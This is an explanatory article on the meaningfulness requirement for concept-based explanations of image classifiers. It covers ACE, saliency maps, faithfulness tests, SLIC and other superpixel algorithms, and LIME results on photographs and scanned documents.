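# The meaningfulness requirement for concept-based explanations of image classifiers

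## What meaningfulness requires of a concept-based explanation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "police van". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers. The first layer receives the colour values of the pixels, each layer computes new numbers for the next, and the last layer produces the class scores. The numbers in between are called hidden activations. If the activations of one layer serve as coordinates, every picture becomes a point in an activation space, where pictures that the network treats alike lie close together. Because training, rather than a programmer, determines how the network computes its activations, a person who prints them out for a photograph of a police van learns almost nothing about why "police van" got the highest score.

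A concept-based explanation describes what a classifier responds to in terms of concepts, which are properties, parts, textures or objects that people can recognise across many images, such as "wheel" or "striped". An explanation of the class "police van" might consist of a few image pieces showing tyres and police logos, each with a number for how much it matters. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) sets out three properties that such explanations should have: meaningfulness, coherency and importance. Roughly, meaningfulness requires that an image piece make sense to people when they see it alone. The requirement exists because people have had trouble with an older kind of explanation, which works pixel by pixel.

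### The trouble with pixels

A pixel-importance map, or saliency map, gives every pixel of one picture a number for how much it contributed to one class score. Software usually paints the numbers over the picture as a heatmap. Gradient methods get the numbers by computing how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Masking methods hide parts of the picture and record what happens to the score. A mask is a map that specifies for each pixel whether it belongs to a region, and to mask a region is to hide it from the model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the picture I by many random masks M and define the importance of a pixel λ as the average score f over the masks that leave that pixel visible:

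S(λ) = E( f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 )

⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A pixel counts as important if the score tends to stay high whenever that pixel remains visible. In one example, ResNet50, a widely used classifier, detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

A saliency map shows where to look in a picture. That can be enough when the picture contains one odd animal, but usually it isn't. A bright patch over a wheel doesn't show whether the network responds to the round outline, the black rubber or the shine of the hub. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, likewise object that heatmaps show where a model attends but not what it recognises there. A map also covers only one picture. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, give the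 example of maps for two cat photographs, one with brighter ears than the other. Comparing the two maps doesn't show how much ears matter to the class "cat".

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people read saliency maps correctly. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to find out whether it had learned to use the object or the caption. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw pictures with their saliency maps and rated how much the object and the caption had mattered to the network. The workers got the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment was small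 and covered two kinds of map, so it doesn't show that every saliency method fails, but it does show that people can confidently draw the wrong conclusion from such a map.

Later evidence is more mixed. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that compared people who had the maps with people who had no explanation, 55% reported some benefit, 30% some harm and 70% some null result (a single study can report all three). The maps helped most reliably when people had to catch a classifier relying on something it should ignore. One harm is that when a map highlights an informative part of the picture, people tend to infer that the classifier is right, and some then go along with its mistakes.

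### From pixels to segments

Kim and colleagues attributed the difficulty to a mismatch between networks, which operate on pixel values and activations, and people, who think in higher-level terms. An explanation has to translate between the two. In their method, TCAV, a person defines a concept by collecting examples, such as photographs of striped things, and the method measures how sensitive a class score is to that concept. Because someone has to think of the concept beforehand, Ghorbani and colleagues objected that the range of possible concepts is unlimited and that people may ask about the wrong ones. They built ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which cuts images of a class into pieces and groups the pieces into candidate concepts without human labels.

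Such a piece is a segment, meaning a group of pixels in one image that an explanation treats as a single unit. ACE uses superpixels, which are segments that a simple algorithm makes by grouping nearby pixels of similar colour, without any knowledge of objects. Aghaeipoor, Asgarian and Sabokrou (2023), in *A Unified Concept-Based System for Local, Global, and Misclassification Explanations*, note that there is little consensus on the terms "superpixel", "segment" and "concept", and they treat the segments of an image as its initial concepts. Distinguishing segments from concepts avoids confusion, because a concept recurs across images and a segment is at best an example of it.

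Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) argue in *MorphoSHAP* that changing the units changes the explanation, even under the same scoring rule. They write that pixels have little meaning in isolation, while superpixels may split one structure or merge several. The meaningfulness requirement therefore applies to how an image is divided into units as well as to how those units are scored.

### The three properties

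Ghorbani and colleagues do not define their central term, "concept". They write that a "precise definition of a concept is not easy" and list desired properties instead.

Meaningfulness has two requirements. First, a single example should be "semantically meaningful on its own". Individual pixels may not meet this requirement, but a segment that contains a texture or a part of an object does. Second, meaningfulness "should also correspond to different individuals associating similar meanings to the concept".

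A segment can be meaningful to each viewer without viewers agreeing on what it means. One may see a smooth grey patch as road and another as overcast sky. The two requirements also apply to different things. "On its own" applies to a single segment, seen without the rest of the photograph, while agreement applies to the concept, which viewers normally see as a set of segments. The other segments in the set can give meaning to a patch that means little alone. For example, among five grey patches, two with lane markings are enough to make all five look like road. Showing people several segments together, or the photographs around them, is therefore an easier test than showing them one segment on its own.

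Coherency requires that examples of one concept look alike to people and differ from examples of other concepts. For instance, all examples of "black and white striped" should have black and white stripes. Segments can be meaningful without being coherent. In one case, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts. A viewer can easily make sense of each, but would probably call all three "ocean".

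A concept is important for a class when its presence is "necessary for the true prediction" of that class's pictures, so that the classifier would get them wrong without it. What is necessary depends on what the classifier has learned, and can differ from what a sensible person would pick. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate the definition by saying that the object to be predicted is necessary and the background colour is not, but in their own results for the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training pictures they inspected.

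Ghorbani and colleagues call the list "a good starting point" and do not claim that it is complete. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, collect the measures that researchers apply to discovered concepts, including completeness (whether the concepts suffice to explain the model), correctness, causality, diversity and purity. *FACE* (2025), which presents a newer concept-extraction method, lists two criteria, high faithfulness and low complexity. Neither list includes meaningfulness, although *FACE* starts from the premise that users must be able to understand the explanation. Both devote more of their criteria to agreement with the model than the 2019 list does.

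### Faithfulness, deletion and insertion

Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the model does. Kumar and Ahuja strictly define an explanation as completely faithful if a stand-in given only the explanation reproduces the model's output for every input. They add that the stand-in should be as simple as possible, since it represents the reasoning that a human reader would have to do.

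Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language-processing software, calls it dangerous to conflate the two and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Faithfulness also differs from importance, which is a property of a concept rather than of an explanation. For example, an explanation that ranks asphalt as the least important concept for "police van" is faithful on that point if asphalt really is unimportant to the model.

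In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) found that none of the faithfulness measures they tested predicted which explanation methods would help people anticipate a classifier's answers. Their 1,150 participants studied a classifier's answers, some with saliency maps and some without, and then had to predict its answers on new pictures. On photographs of huskies and wolves, where the classifier relied on the background, the best method raised people's accuracy by about a third over the group without explanations. On a set of photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures, no method did better than no explanation at all. The classifier had got half of those photographs wrong. Colin and colleagues also point out that a person's agreement with an explanation does not show that it reflects how the model works.

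Researchers usually test faithfulness by hiding or revealing parts of the image. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two such tests because human judgement cannot show what caused a classifier's decision. For example, if a classifier recognises cars partly by the road under them, an evaluator who rewards saliency maps for highlighting the car will penalise a map that correctly highlights the road.

- **Deletion test.** A program hides pixels from most to least important, as the explanation ranks them, and records the class probability along the way. A good explanation makes the probability fall early, so a small area under the curve is better.
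- **Insertion test.** The program starts from a blank or blurred picture and reveals pixels in the same order. A good explanation makes the probability rise early, so a large area is better.

Both tests also work on segments, which the program hides or reveals whole. Aghaeipoor and colleagues ran them this way on 1,000 random images. Their method scored 0.71 on insertion and 0.26 on deletion, compared with 0.46 and 0.40 for LIME, an older method that scores superpixels.

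The results of these tests can depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues saw that revealing an oval region on a plain canvas could lead a classifier to report a balloon, so they start the insertion test from a blurred picture. For deletion they chose a constant colour, since a good classifier can often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings. The balloon problem also applies to segments, because every segment has an outline. Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests as evidence of faithfulness. They argue that nobody knows how to remove one concept without disturbing others, and that the altered pictures may be so unlike real ones that the model's response to them means little. They instead measure how well a simple stand-in model reproduces the original model's scores. The dispute is still open. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*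 (2026), a thesis on explanations of language models, describes faithfulness as something that researchers can assess only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different answers.

### Three claims about one segment

Calling a segment "meaningful" can imply that a person can make sense of it, that it contains exactly one concept, and that the model relies on that concept.

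Only the claim about a person is the meaningfulness property. Its two clauses mention examples, individuals and meanings, but not the classifier. The wording on images also allows any segment "containing" a texture concept or an object-part concept to qualify, even though the segment may well contain another concept too.

Reliance belongs under importance, but the 2019 definition covers a concept's importance to a whole class of pictures, while a deletion test on one photograph only tests reliance in that photograph. A classifier might need the logo to recognise one badly lit van but not most others, so a large drop in its score on a single picture is weak evidence that the logo is important for the class.

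The list does not include the one-concept claim. It appears a little later, when Ghorbani and colleagues explain why they chose superpixels over semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a named class such as road or sky. Superpixels are fast to compute and come in any size, but some segments are meaningless and others capture numerous textures and objects "instead of isolating one meaningful concept". That sentence lists these as separate faults, so a segment that captures several things is flawed but not meaningless. There is some support for reading the one-concept claim as part of meaningfulness, because the remark falls in a passage on how ACE tries to achieve meaningfulness, and isolating one concept seems to be part of that effort. Even so, the remark describes what good segmentation would produce, and the definition does not require a segment to isolate one concept.

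A photograph of a police van illustrates the differences. Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, trained on ImageNet, and found that the classifier recognises police vans by the tyre and the police logo. Asphalt appears in almost every police-van picture but is not important. The last row of the table adds a hypothetical segment that a superpixel algorithm could produce where a dark tyre meets dark road.

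| Segment | Can a person make sense of it? | Does it hold exactly one concept? | Does the model rely on the concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Police logo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asphalt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tyre with a strip of asphalt | Yes, as a wheel on a road | No | On the tyre, not on the asphalt |

Asphalt shows that a concept can be meaningful without being used by the model. People can name it, its examples resemble one another, and it appears in nearly every picture, but the classifier can do without it. The mixed segment raises a different problem. If a program hides it and the score for "police van" drops, the drop doesn't show which of its two concepts was responsible, and a reader who labels the segment "road" will credit the wrong one.

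The reverse of the asphalt case is also possible. Ghorbani and colleagues concede that things the network treats as similar may not look similar to people, so a classifier could depend on a pattern that no viewer can name. A segment showing such a pattern would count as important but not as meaningful.

The "Yes" entries in the one-concept column are open to question. A police logo can consist of a badge and some lettering, and a tyre comes with a rim. Whether each is one concept or two depends on how finely one divides concepts, and the 2019 paper leaves "concept" undefined, so it gives no rule for counting them.

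## Superpixels: grouping pixels by colour and position

The superpixel algorithms that ACE uses are older than concept-based explanations. Their designers mostly wanted to save computing time, since a few hundred segments are easier to process than a hundred thousand pixels. Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011), in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, call superpixels "perceptually meaningful" regions, but they use the phrase more loosely than Ghorbani and colleagues do. They measured how closely segment borders followed human-drawn outlines, how fast each algorithm ran, and how much the segments helped other software label objects, but they did not ask people to identify individual segments.

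### SLIC step by step

SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) treats each pixel as five numbers, two for its position and three for its colour. The colour values come from CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. The user chooses k, the number of segments wanted.

1. It places k seeds on a regular grid. The spacing between them is S = √(N/k), where N is the number of pixels in the picture. It then shifts each seed to the spot with the least colour change among the nine pixels around it, so that no seed starts on an edge or on a stray odd-coloured pixel.
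2. It assigns each pixel to the seed, or segment centre, that is nearest in colour and position combined. To save time it compares each centre only with the pixels in a square of side 2S around it.
3. It moves each centre to the average colour and position of the pixels that it has just received.
4. It repeats the assignment and the update. Ten rounds are enough for most pictures.
5. It gives any stray pixels that have ended up cut off from their own segment to a neighbouring one.

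ACE cuts each picture at three resolutions, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. A picture at Inception-V3's input size of 299 by 299 has 89,401 pixels. For 15 segments, the spacing S between seeds is the square root of 89,401/15, or about 77 pixels. It is about 42 pixels for 50 segments and 33 for 80.

The distance in step 2 has to combine colour with position, which come in different units. If d_c is the colour distance between a pixel and a centre, and d_s is the distance between them in pixels, then

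D = √( d_c² + (d_s / S)² · m² )

Dividing by S makes the position term independent of segment size. The number m sets the weight of position relative to colour. Raising m makes segments more compact and more uniform in size and shape, but they follow colour edges less closely. Achanta and colleagues use m = 10 by default and suggest a range from 1 to 40.

Suppose S is 42, m is 10, and a pixel of dark road lies between two centres, one on a dark tyre 15 pixels away and one on the road 27 pixels away. The pixel has exactly the road centre's colour and differs from the tyre centre by 5 colour units. Its SLIC distance to the road centre is (27/42) × 10, or about 6.4, and to the tyre centre √(5² + (15/42 × 10)²), or about 6.1, so SLIC puts the road pixel in the tyre's segment. With m at 5, the distances would be about 3.2 and 5.3, and the pixel would go to the road. SLIC makes thousands of such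 assignments, and no setting of m gets them all right, because the right weight for colour depends on how much neighbouring objects differ in colour.

The search square also limits the size of a segment. With 50 segments, each one can include only pixels within about 42 pixels of its centre in each direction, so it is at most about 84 pixels wide, apart from strays added in the last step. A van 200 pixels wide must therefore be split into at least three segments, even if it is all one shade of white.

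### Quickshift and Felzenszwalb's method

Two other algorithms appear often in explanation software. *Quick Shift and Kernel Methods for Mode Seeking* (Vedaldi and Soatto, 2008) introduced one of them, quickshift, which also uses colour and position together but has no seeds. According to the documentation of the image-processing library VLFeat, the program first estimates how crowded each pixel's neighbourhood is by counting pixels close in both position and colour. It then links each pixel to the nearest one in a more crowded neighbourhood and cuts the links longer than a chosen threshold. The pixels that remain linked form a segment.

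Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's 2004 method starts with every pixel as its own segment and goes through pairs of neighbouring pixels from the most alike to the least alike. According to Reza's lecture slides on computer vision, it merges the two segments that a pair connects if the difference between the segments is small relative to the differences inside them. It can therefore merge two segments despite a strong contrast between them if both are already varied, as in grass or gravel, but keep two smooth surfaces separate even when the contrast between them is weak.

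Neither Quickshift nor Felzenszwalb's method lets the user set the number of segments. On one test photograph, with the settings from scikit-image's *Comparison of segmentation and superpixel algorithms*, Quickshift made 695 segments and Felzenszwalb's method made 194. SLIC made 196, although it was set to make 250. Achanta and colleagues found that Felzenszwalb's method matched hand-drawn outlines best: at about 500 segments, 84% of the outline pixels lay within two pixels of a segment border, against 82% for SLIC and 79% for Quickshift. However, its segments were very irregular in size and shape, and they spilled over object borders more than those of SLIC or Quickshift.

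### What colour can and cannot pick out

Grouping by colour yields a meaningful segment when a thing has a fairly uniform colour that differs from its surroundings. A dark logo on a white door or a patch of sky between roofs will often come out as one recognisable region. But the algorithm uses only colour and position, and *Superpixel Anything* (Walther, Giraud and Clément, 2025) notes that object boundaries are not always strongly correlated with colour. Where colour boundaries and object boundaries differ, one of two errors follows.

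In a mixing error, one segment contains parts of both an object and its background, such as a tyre with a strip of asphalt. This happens when the two have similar colours, or when the object is too thin to get a segment of its own. In a splitting error, one object is divided into several segments because it is large, or because it has shadows, highlights or markings. A viewer who sees only a segment from the middle of a white van door could take it for a wall.

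Textures are especially difficult because many consist of contrasting colours. A segment needs at least one black stripe and one white stripe to show a black-and-white striped texture. If the stripes are wide enough, an algorithm that groups similar colours tends to put the two in separate segments, each of which looks like a strip of plain colour.

Researchers who compare superpixel algorithms watch mixing much more closely than splitting. A standard measure is achievable segmentation accuracy, which Giraud and Clément (2024), in *Superpixel Segmentation*, define for segments S_k and hand-drawn objects G_j in an image I as

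ASA = (1/|I|) · Σ_k max_j |S_k ∩ G_j|

The score counts only each segment's overlap with the object it covers most. If 700 of a segment's 1,000 pixels are tyre and 300 are road, it contributes 700. Splitting an object does not lower the score, so a tyre in eight clean pieces gets full marks, as would a picture in which every pixel was its own segment. That is reasonable for the original purpose, because superpixels are meant to be smaller than objects so that other software can combine them, but the score is a poor guide to whether a person can tell what a segment shows.

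Larger segments reduce splitting but raise the risk of mixing. *Re-purposing SAM into Efficient Visual Projectors for MLLM-Based Referring Image Segmentation* (Yang and Gong, 2025) describes the same trade-off in systems that pass square image patches to a language model: large patches blend boats with buildings, while dozens of small ones all show the same water. Giraud and Clément call superpixel segmentation ill-posed because it requires regions that fit objects and also keep a similar size and shape. They show that an algorithm can divide a thin grey strip between the two areas beside it, give it to one of them, or trace it with a distorted segment, and that all three results seem defensible. *SUPERVISE* (Walther, Giraud and Clément, 2026), a comparison of 31 algorithms on seven image collections, also concludes that no division of an image is uniquely best. Some newer explanation methods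 avoid the problem by taking their segments from SAM, the Segment Anything Model, which has learned to outline objects and parts.

### LIME: segments as the units of an explanation

In LIME, unlike in ACE, the segments themselves make up the explanation, so errors in the segments pass straight to the reader. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain a single prediction of any classifier, without access to its inner workings. For images, the program divides the picture into superpixels and makes many copies of it, each with a random subset of the superpixels greyed out. It runs the classifier on every copy and then fits a simple formula that predicts the class probability from which superpixels are visible:

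g(z′) = w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … + w_d z′_d

Here z′_i is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is grey, and d is the number of superpixels. The program picks the weights w that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

f(z) is the classifier's probability for an altered copy z, and π(z) is a number that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original, so that lightly altered copies count most. A superpixel with a large positive weight speaks for the class. To keep the result readable, LIME limits how many superpixels can have a weight at all. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives LIME's defaults as 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered copies. Fifty superpixels allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, so the weights are estimates from a tiny sample, and a second run with different random copies can give different ones.

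In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, Google's image classifier Inception gave a picture of an acoustic guitar a 32% probability of showing an electric guitar and 24% of showing an acoustic one. The superpixels that LIME selected for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which made the mistake understandable. In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. Of 27 people who saw its predictions without explanations, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Superpixels worked well there because snow is a large, pale, even area and people could see the rest of the photograph. The result does not show that people would have recognised the snow patches alone.

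Superpixels also limit what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Showing some superpixels and hiding others cannot explain this model, because the tone covers the whole image. A more common problem arises when one segment contains several things, since LIME gives each segment only one weight. For this reason, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared several superpixel algorithms on malaria images in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, and found that the areas LIME marked as relevant varied with the algorithm. LIME uses Quickshift by default.

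### Scanned documents

Scanned pages are hard to segment by colour because most of the page is white, the ink is black, and layout holds a region together. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested LIME on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories. They trained a ResNet-50 on the 320,000 training pages and explained its predictions on test pages from invoices, budgets and forms, three classes that it often confused. They changed only the segments, keeping the classifier and fitting procedure the same.

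Besides Quickshift and SLIC, they tried boxes around each piece of text, which they got from text-recognition software, and a plain four-by-four grid over the page. They also combined the text boxes with grids of various sizes that filled in the rest of the page. They hid segments by painting them black and varied the number of altered copies from 100 to 8,000.

Stability in their results is the average rank correlation between repeated runs on the same page, where 1 means every run ranks the segments in the same order. Fidelity is R², the share of the variation in the classifier's output that the fitted formula reproduces. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

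| Segments | Stability | Fidelity (R²) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and one background segment | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
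| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes have the best insertion and deletion scores, and both superpixel algorithms do worse than text boxes on every measure. Quickshift's insertion and deletion scores are almost the same. Hiding or revealing segments in random order should also give two roughly equal scores, since both tests would pass through similar half-hidden pages. Quickshift's ranking of segments therefore seems to carry very little information about what the classifier uses. Its deletion score looks good on its own, but it is probably low because the classifier fails as soon as black patches cover part of the page. Telnoff and colleagues give the plain grid a deletion score of 0.389 in their text but 0.126 in their results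 table. Both figures are worse than SLIC's.

A method can score well on stability and fidelity even when its ranking is wrong. In the row with a single background segment, the explanations were quite stable and had the highest fidelity of all, yet deletion came out above insertion, so the ranking did worse than a random one should.

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the gains to regions that match the structure of a document. They also note that such regions are often fewer, and their results suggest that the number of regions explains much of the stability. The most stable choice was a four by four grid, whose 16 cells ignore the page's layout and may cut a line of text in half. With 16 weights to estimate instead of a hundred or more, the same number of altered copies gives a more precise estimate of each weight. In the combinations of text boxes and grids, the text boxes stay intact, but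 stability falls from 0.843 to 0.615, below SLIC's 0.792, as the number of background cells increases. Stability also fell across individual pages as the number of segments rose.

Meaning, or at least a close fit to the text, does seem to matter for insertion and deletion, where text boxes clearly beat the plain grid. The experiment doesn't show how much it matters, because it did not compare text boxes with an equal number of arbitrary rectangles of similar size. It also did not test whether the segments made sense to people.

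A close fit matters most for the identification codes. Earlier studies found that many RVL-CDIP pages carry printed numbers that differ by class, and that classifiers use these as a shortcut instead of learning what an invoice looks like. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages, and on 15 of them LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important segment. LIME with SLIC put the code among its top five segments on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39, and on one page it ranked 71st. Because a code is small, SLIC tends to merge it with the blank paper around it, and this mixing error hides the shortcut an auditor would want to find.

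The comparison favours text boxes because it starts from pages where they had succeeded, and Telnoff and colleagues do not report whether SLIC found codes that the boxes missed. They did not run this check on the plain grid either. The grid's high stability would help little here, since a cell covering a sixteenth of the page could hold the code along with a letterhead and a date, and a reader would have no reason to single out the code.

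### Grids and superpixels on photographs

For ordinary photographs, Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, come closer to comparing methods with the number of segments held fixed. They split a range of masking methods into parts and recombined the parts into more than 300 pipelines. The pipelines differed in how they cut the picture into segments, how they chose which segments to hide, how many altered copies they made, and which of five formulas, including LIME's, they used to turn the results into importance scores. They also differed in whether every pixel in a segment got the same score or the scores blended smoothly across borders. Pihlgren and Främling ran each pipeline on three classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which required close to a billion runs of the classifiers.

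They cut the pictures either into a 7 by 7 grid of squares, as Petsiuk and colleagues had done, or into segments using SLIC set to 49. SLIC often returns fewer segments than requested, so the numbers match only approximately. Their quality score, symmetric relevance gain, is the insertion-type score minus the deletion-type score, in percentage points. The subtraction makes rankings of methods depend less on what replaces the hidden pixels. A random order should score about zero.

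With LIME's formula and one number per segment, the grid scored 15.0 and SLIC 17.4. SLIC also scored higher with the other formulas, for instance 18.0 against 15.8 with the RISE formula and 17.5 against 14.6 with SHAP, a relative of LIME. Blending across borders improved the scores for both kinds of segment, with LIME's rising to 16.8 for the grid and 18.2 for SLIC. Except for one formula that did markedly worse on the grid, the choice of formula made less difference than the choice of segments. The number of altered copies made a much larger difference. With random hiding, LIME's formula scored 6.8 on 50 copies and 24.1 on 400. Fifty copies are barely enough to determine 49 weights, which fits the idea that Telnoff and colleagues' grid benefited from having few weights to estimate.

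SLIC is worth using on photographs, where colour edges often coincide with object edges, whereas on scanned pages a grid beat it on every measure except deletion. However, squares that ignore the picture's content still got about 86% of SLIC's score with LIME's formula. A square that covers half a wheel, some road and a bit of bumper can score well because it is in the right place, and hiding it removes something that the classifier uses. Such scores depend on where a segment is, and can't show that a person would recognise what is in it. Pihlgren and Främling caution that nobody knows whether the scores track usefulness to people, and that people may read large regions, heatmaps and outlined edges in different ways that the scores do not measure.

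## How ACE turns superpixels into concepts

ACE starts with superpixels that its designers knew were flawed and relies on later steps to remove the bad ones. Ghorbani and colleagues expected a meaningless segment to resemble few others, so grouping similar segments and discarding the outliers should leave mostly meaningful ones. No step directly checks whether a segment makes sense to people, so ACE meets the meaningfulness requirement only to the extent that segments resembling many others also make sense to people.

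### From 50 photographs to 25 clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, one at a time. For "police van", ACE takes 50 random training photographs of police vans. TCAV, which scores importance at the end, works well with 10 to 20 examples of a concept. Fifty photographs supplied enough examples, possibly because the main concepts of a class appear in most of its pictures. One of the paper's reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, asked whether this depends on the dataset. The published paper tests only ImageNet, so it doesn't resolve this.

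SLIC segments every photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture textures, object parts and whole objects. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) reuse this step in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*. Their example of why one resolution is not enough is a basketball photograph in which the superpixel algorithm split a player's jersey in two. At Inception-V3's input size, the average segment covers about 5,960 pixels at the coarsest setting, 1,790 at the middle one and 1,120 at the finest. Even at the coarsest setting, SLIC's search square limits a segment to about 154 pixels across, so a van that fills the frame is still split into several segments.

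Each photograph yields 15 + 50 + 80 = 145 segments, for a total of 7,250 across the class. The finest setting produces 4,000 of these and the coarsest produces 750.

Inception-V3 accepts images of only one size, so ACE enlarges each segment to that size, ignoring its proportions, and fills the area around it with grey. The grey and the stretching can distort the network's response, but the enlargement also lets ACE match things of different sizes. In one class, it put two car windows in the same concept although one was twice as big as the other. This is a drawback when size matters. In the factory inspections that Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) study in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, a small hole in a metal part can be normal and a larger one a defect, but enlarging both to the same size removes the difference in size.

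The program then records each segment's activations at "mixed_8", a late layer of the network. Ghorbani and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that, in the late layers of networks trained on large image collections, the distance between two images' activations is a good measure of how similar the images look to people. Earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures and later ones at matching objects, and "mixed_8" gave the best compromise.

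The k-means algorithm sorts the 7,250 segments into 25 clusters. Like SLIC, it alternates between assigning each item to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its items, but here the items are segments from all 50 photographs and their coordinates are activations. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried Affinity Propagation, which sets the number of clusters automatically. It usually made 30 to 70 clusters, which they then had to merge, and k-means with 25 gave better results. Other researchers have changed some of these settings. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), which describes an interactive tool built on ACE, keeps the 50 photographs and the three resolutions but uses a different layer and 10 clusters by default.

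### The rules for dropping segments and clusters

k-means puts every segment in some cluster, including those that fit nowhere. The program therefore keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each centre. With 25 clusters, at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments survive, or about 14%. The share of the photographs that drops out is smaller, because the three resolutions cover every pixel three times, and a discarded piece of tyre may have a near-duplicate that stays.

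This rule ranks segments by distance but sets no maximum distance, so the program keeps the 40 nearest segments even if they match poorly. It can also discard good examples. The average cluster has 290 members, and if all of them are clear pictures of tyres, the program throws away 250.

It then drops whole clusters. The paper announces three types of cluster to remove but describes only two: infrequent clusters, whose segments come from one or a few photographs, and unpopular clusters, which have very few segments. A cluster stays if it meets any one of these conditions:

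- Its segments come from more than half of the photographs, which means at least 26 of the 50.
- Its segments come from more than a quarter of the photographs, which means at least 13, and it has more than 50 segments.
- It has more than 100 segments.

The program must count the segments in each cluster before trimming it to 40, since otherwise no cluster could meet the last two conditions. TCAV then scores the remaining clusters for importance.

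ACE uses clustering to make concepts coherent and TCAV to measure their importance. For meaningfulness, it relies on segmentation and outlier removal. Segmentation supplies the candidates, and outlier removal is supposed to discard the bad ones. In Ghorbani and colleagues' example of police vans, asphalt appears in almost every photograph, so its segments should form a coherent cluster and be kept. Grass that appears in only one photograph has too few segments to form its own cluster, so ACE should discard them.

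The example shows that the filter removes segments for being rare. A patch of grass makes as much sense to a viewer as a patch of asphalt, but the filter removes it because grass is uncommon in images of police vans. The filter cannot distinguish random, meaningless segments from meaningful ones whose concept appears only a few times, and Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that an outlier can be either.

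### Why ACE does not start from better segments

ACE approximates an ideal described by Ghorbani and colleagues. To satisfy meaningfulness perfectly, a person would go through all the photographs and extract only meaningful segments. A person could also do the clustering, grouping similar segments into concepts and removing the rest.

Ghorbani and colleagues automated the person's choice with superpixels rather than semantic segmentation, even though superpixels give poorer segments. The best semantic segmentation methods used deep neural networks, which took more computing time, and most could not segment the same picture at several resolutions. ACE needs several resolutions because if a method returns the whole van as one region, the clustering step never receives a separate tyre or logo, and the explanation can't include either.

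The NeurIPS reviewer who asked about the 50 photographs also asked whether ACE had been tried with a person in place of the clustering step. The published paper reports no such trial. At two seconds per segment, checking the 7,250 segments of one class would take about four hours, which is feasible for a single audit, but checking all 100 classes would take about 400 hours. Another reviewer warned that segmentation software can "extract garbage", which would make the resulting concepts useless for finding faults in a model. This reviewer wanted the paper to present ACE as a help to human experts rather than a replacement.

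### Rare but meaningful concepts

Dropping rare concepts makes sense for describing a typical police van, but it is risky for finding out what the classifier uses, because a rare concept can still matter to the classifier. The filter runs before TCAV, so ACE never measures the importance of the concepts it removes.

Suppose that 10% of police-van photographs carry a photo agency's watermark and that the classifier relies on it. A sample of 50 photographs would contain about five with the watermark, and would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing the 13 needed for the second condition. The cluster would not reach 100 segments either, because a small watermark yields only a few segments per photograph. ACE would therefore almost certainly miss a shortcut that an auditor would want to know about.

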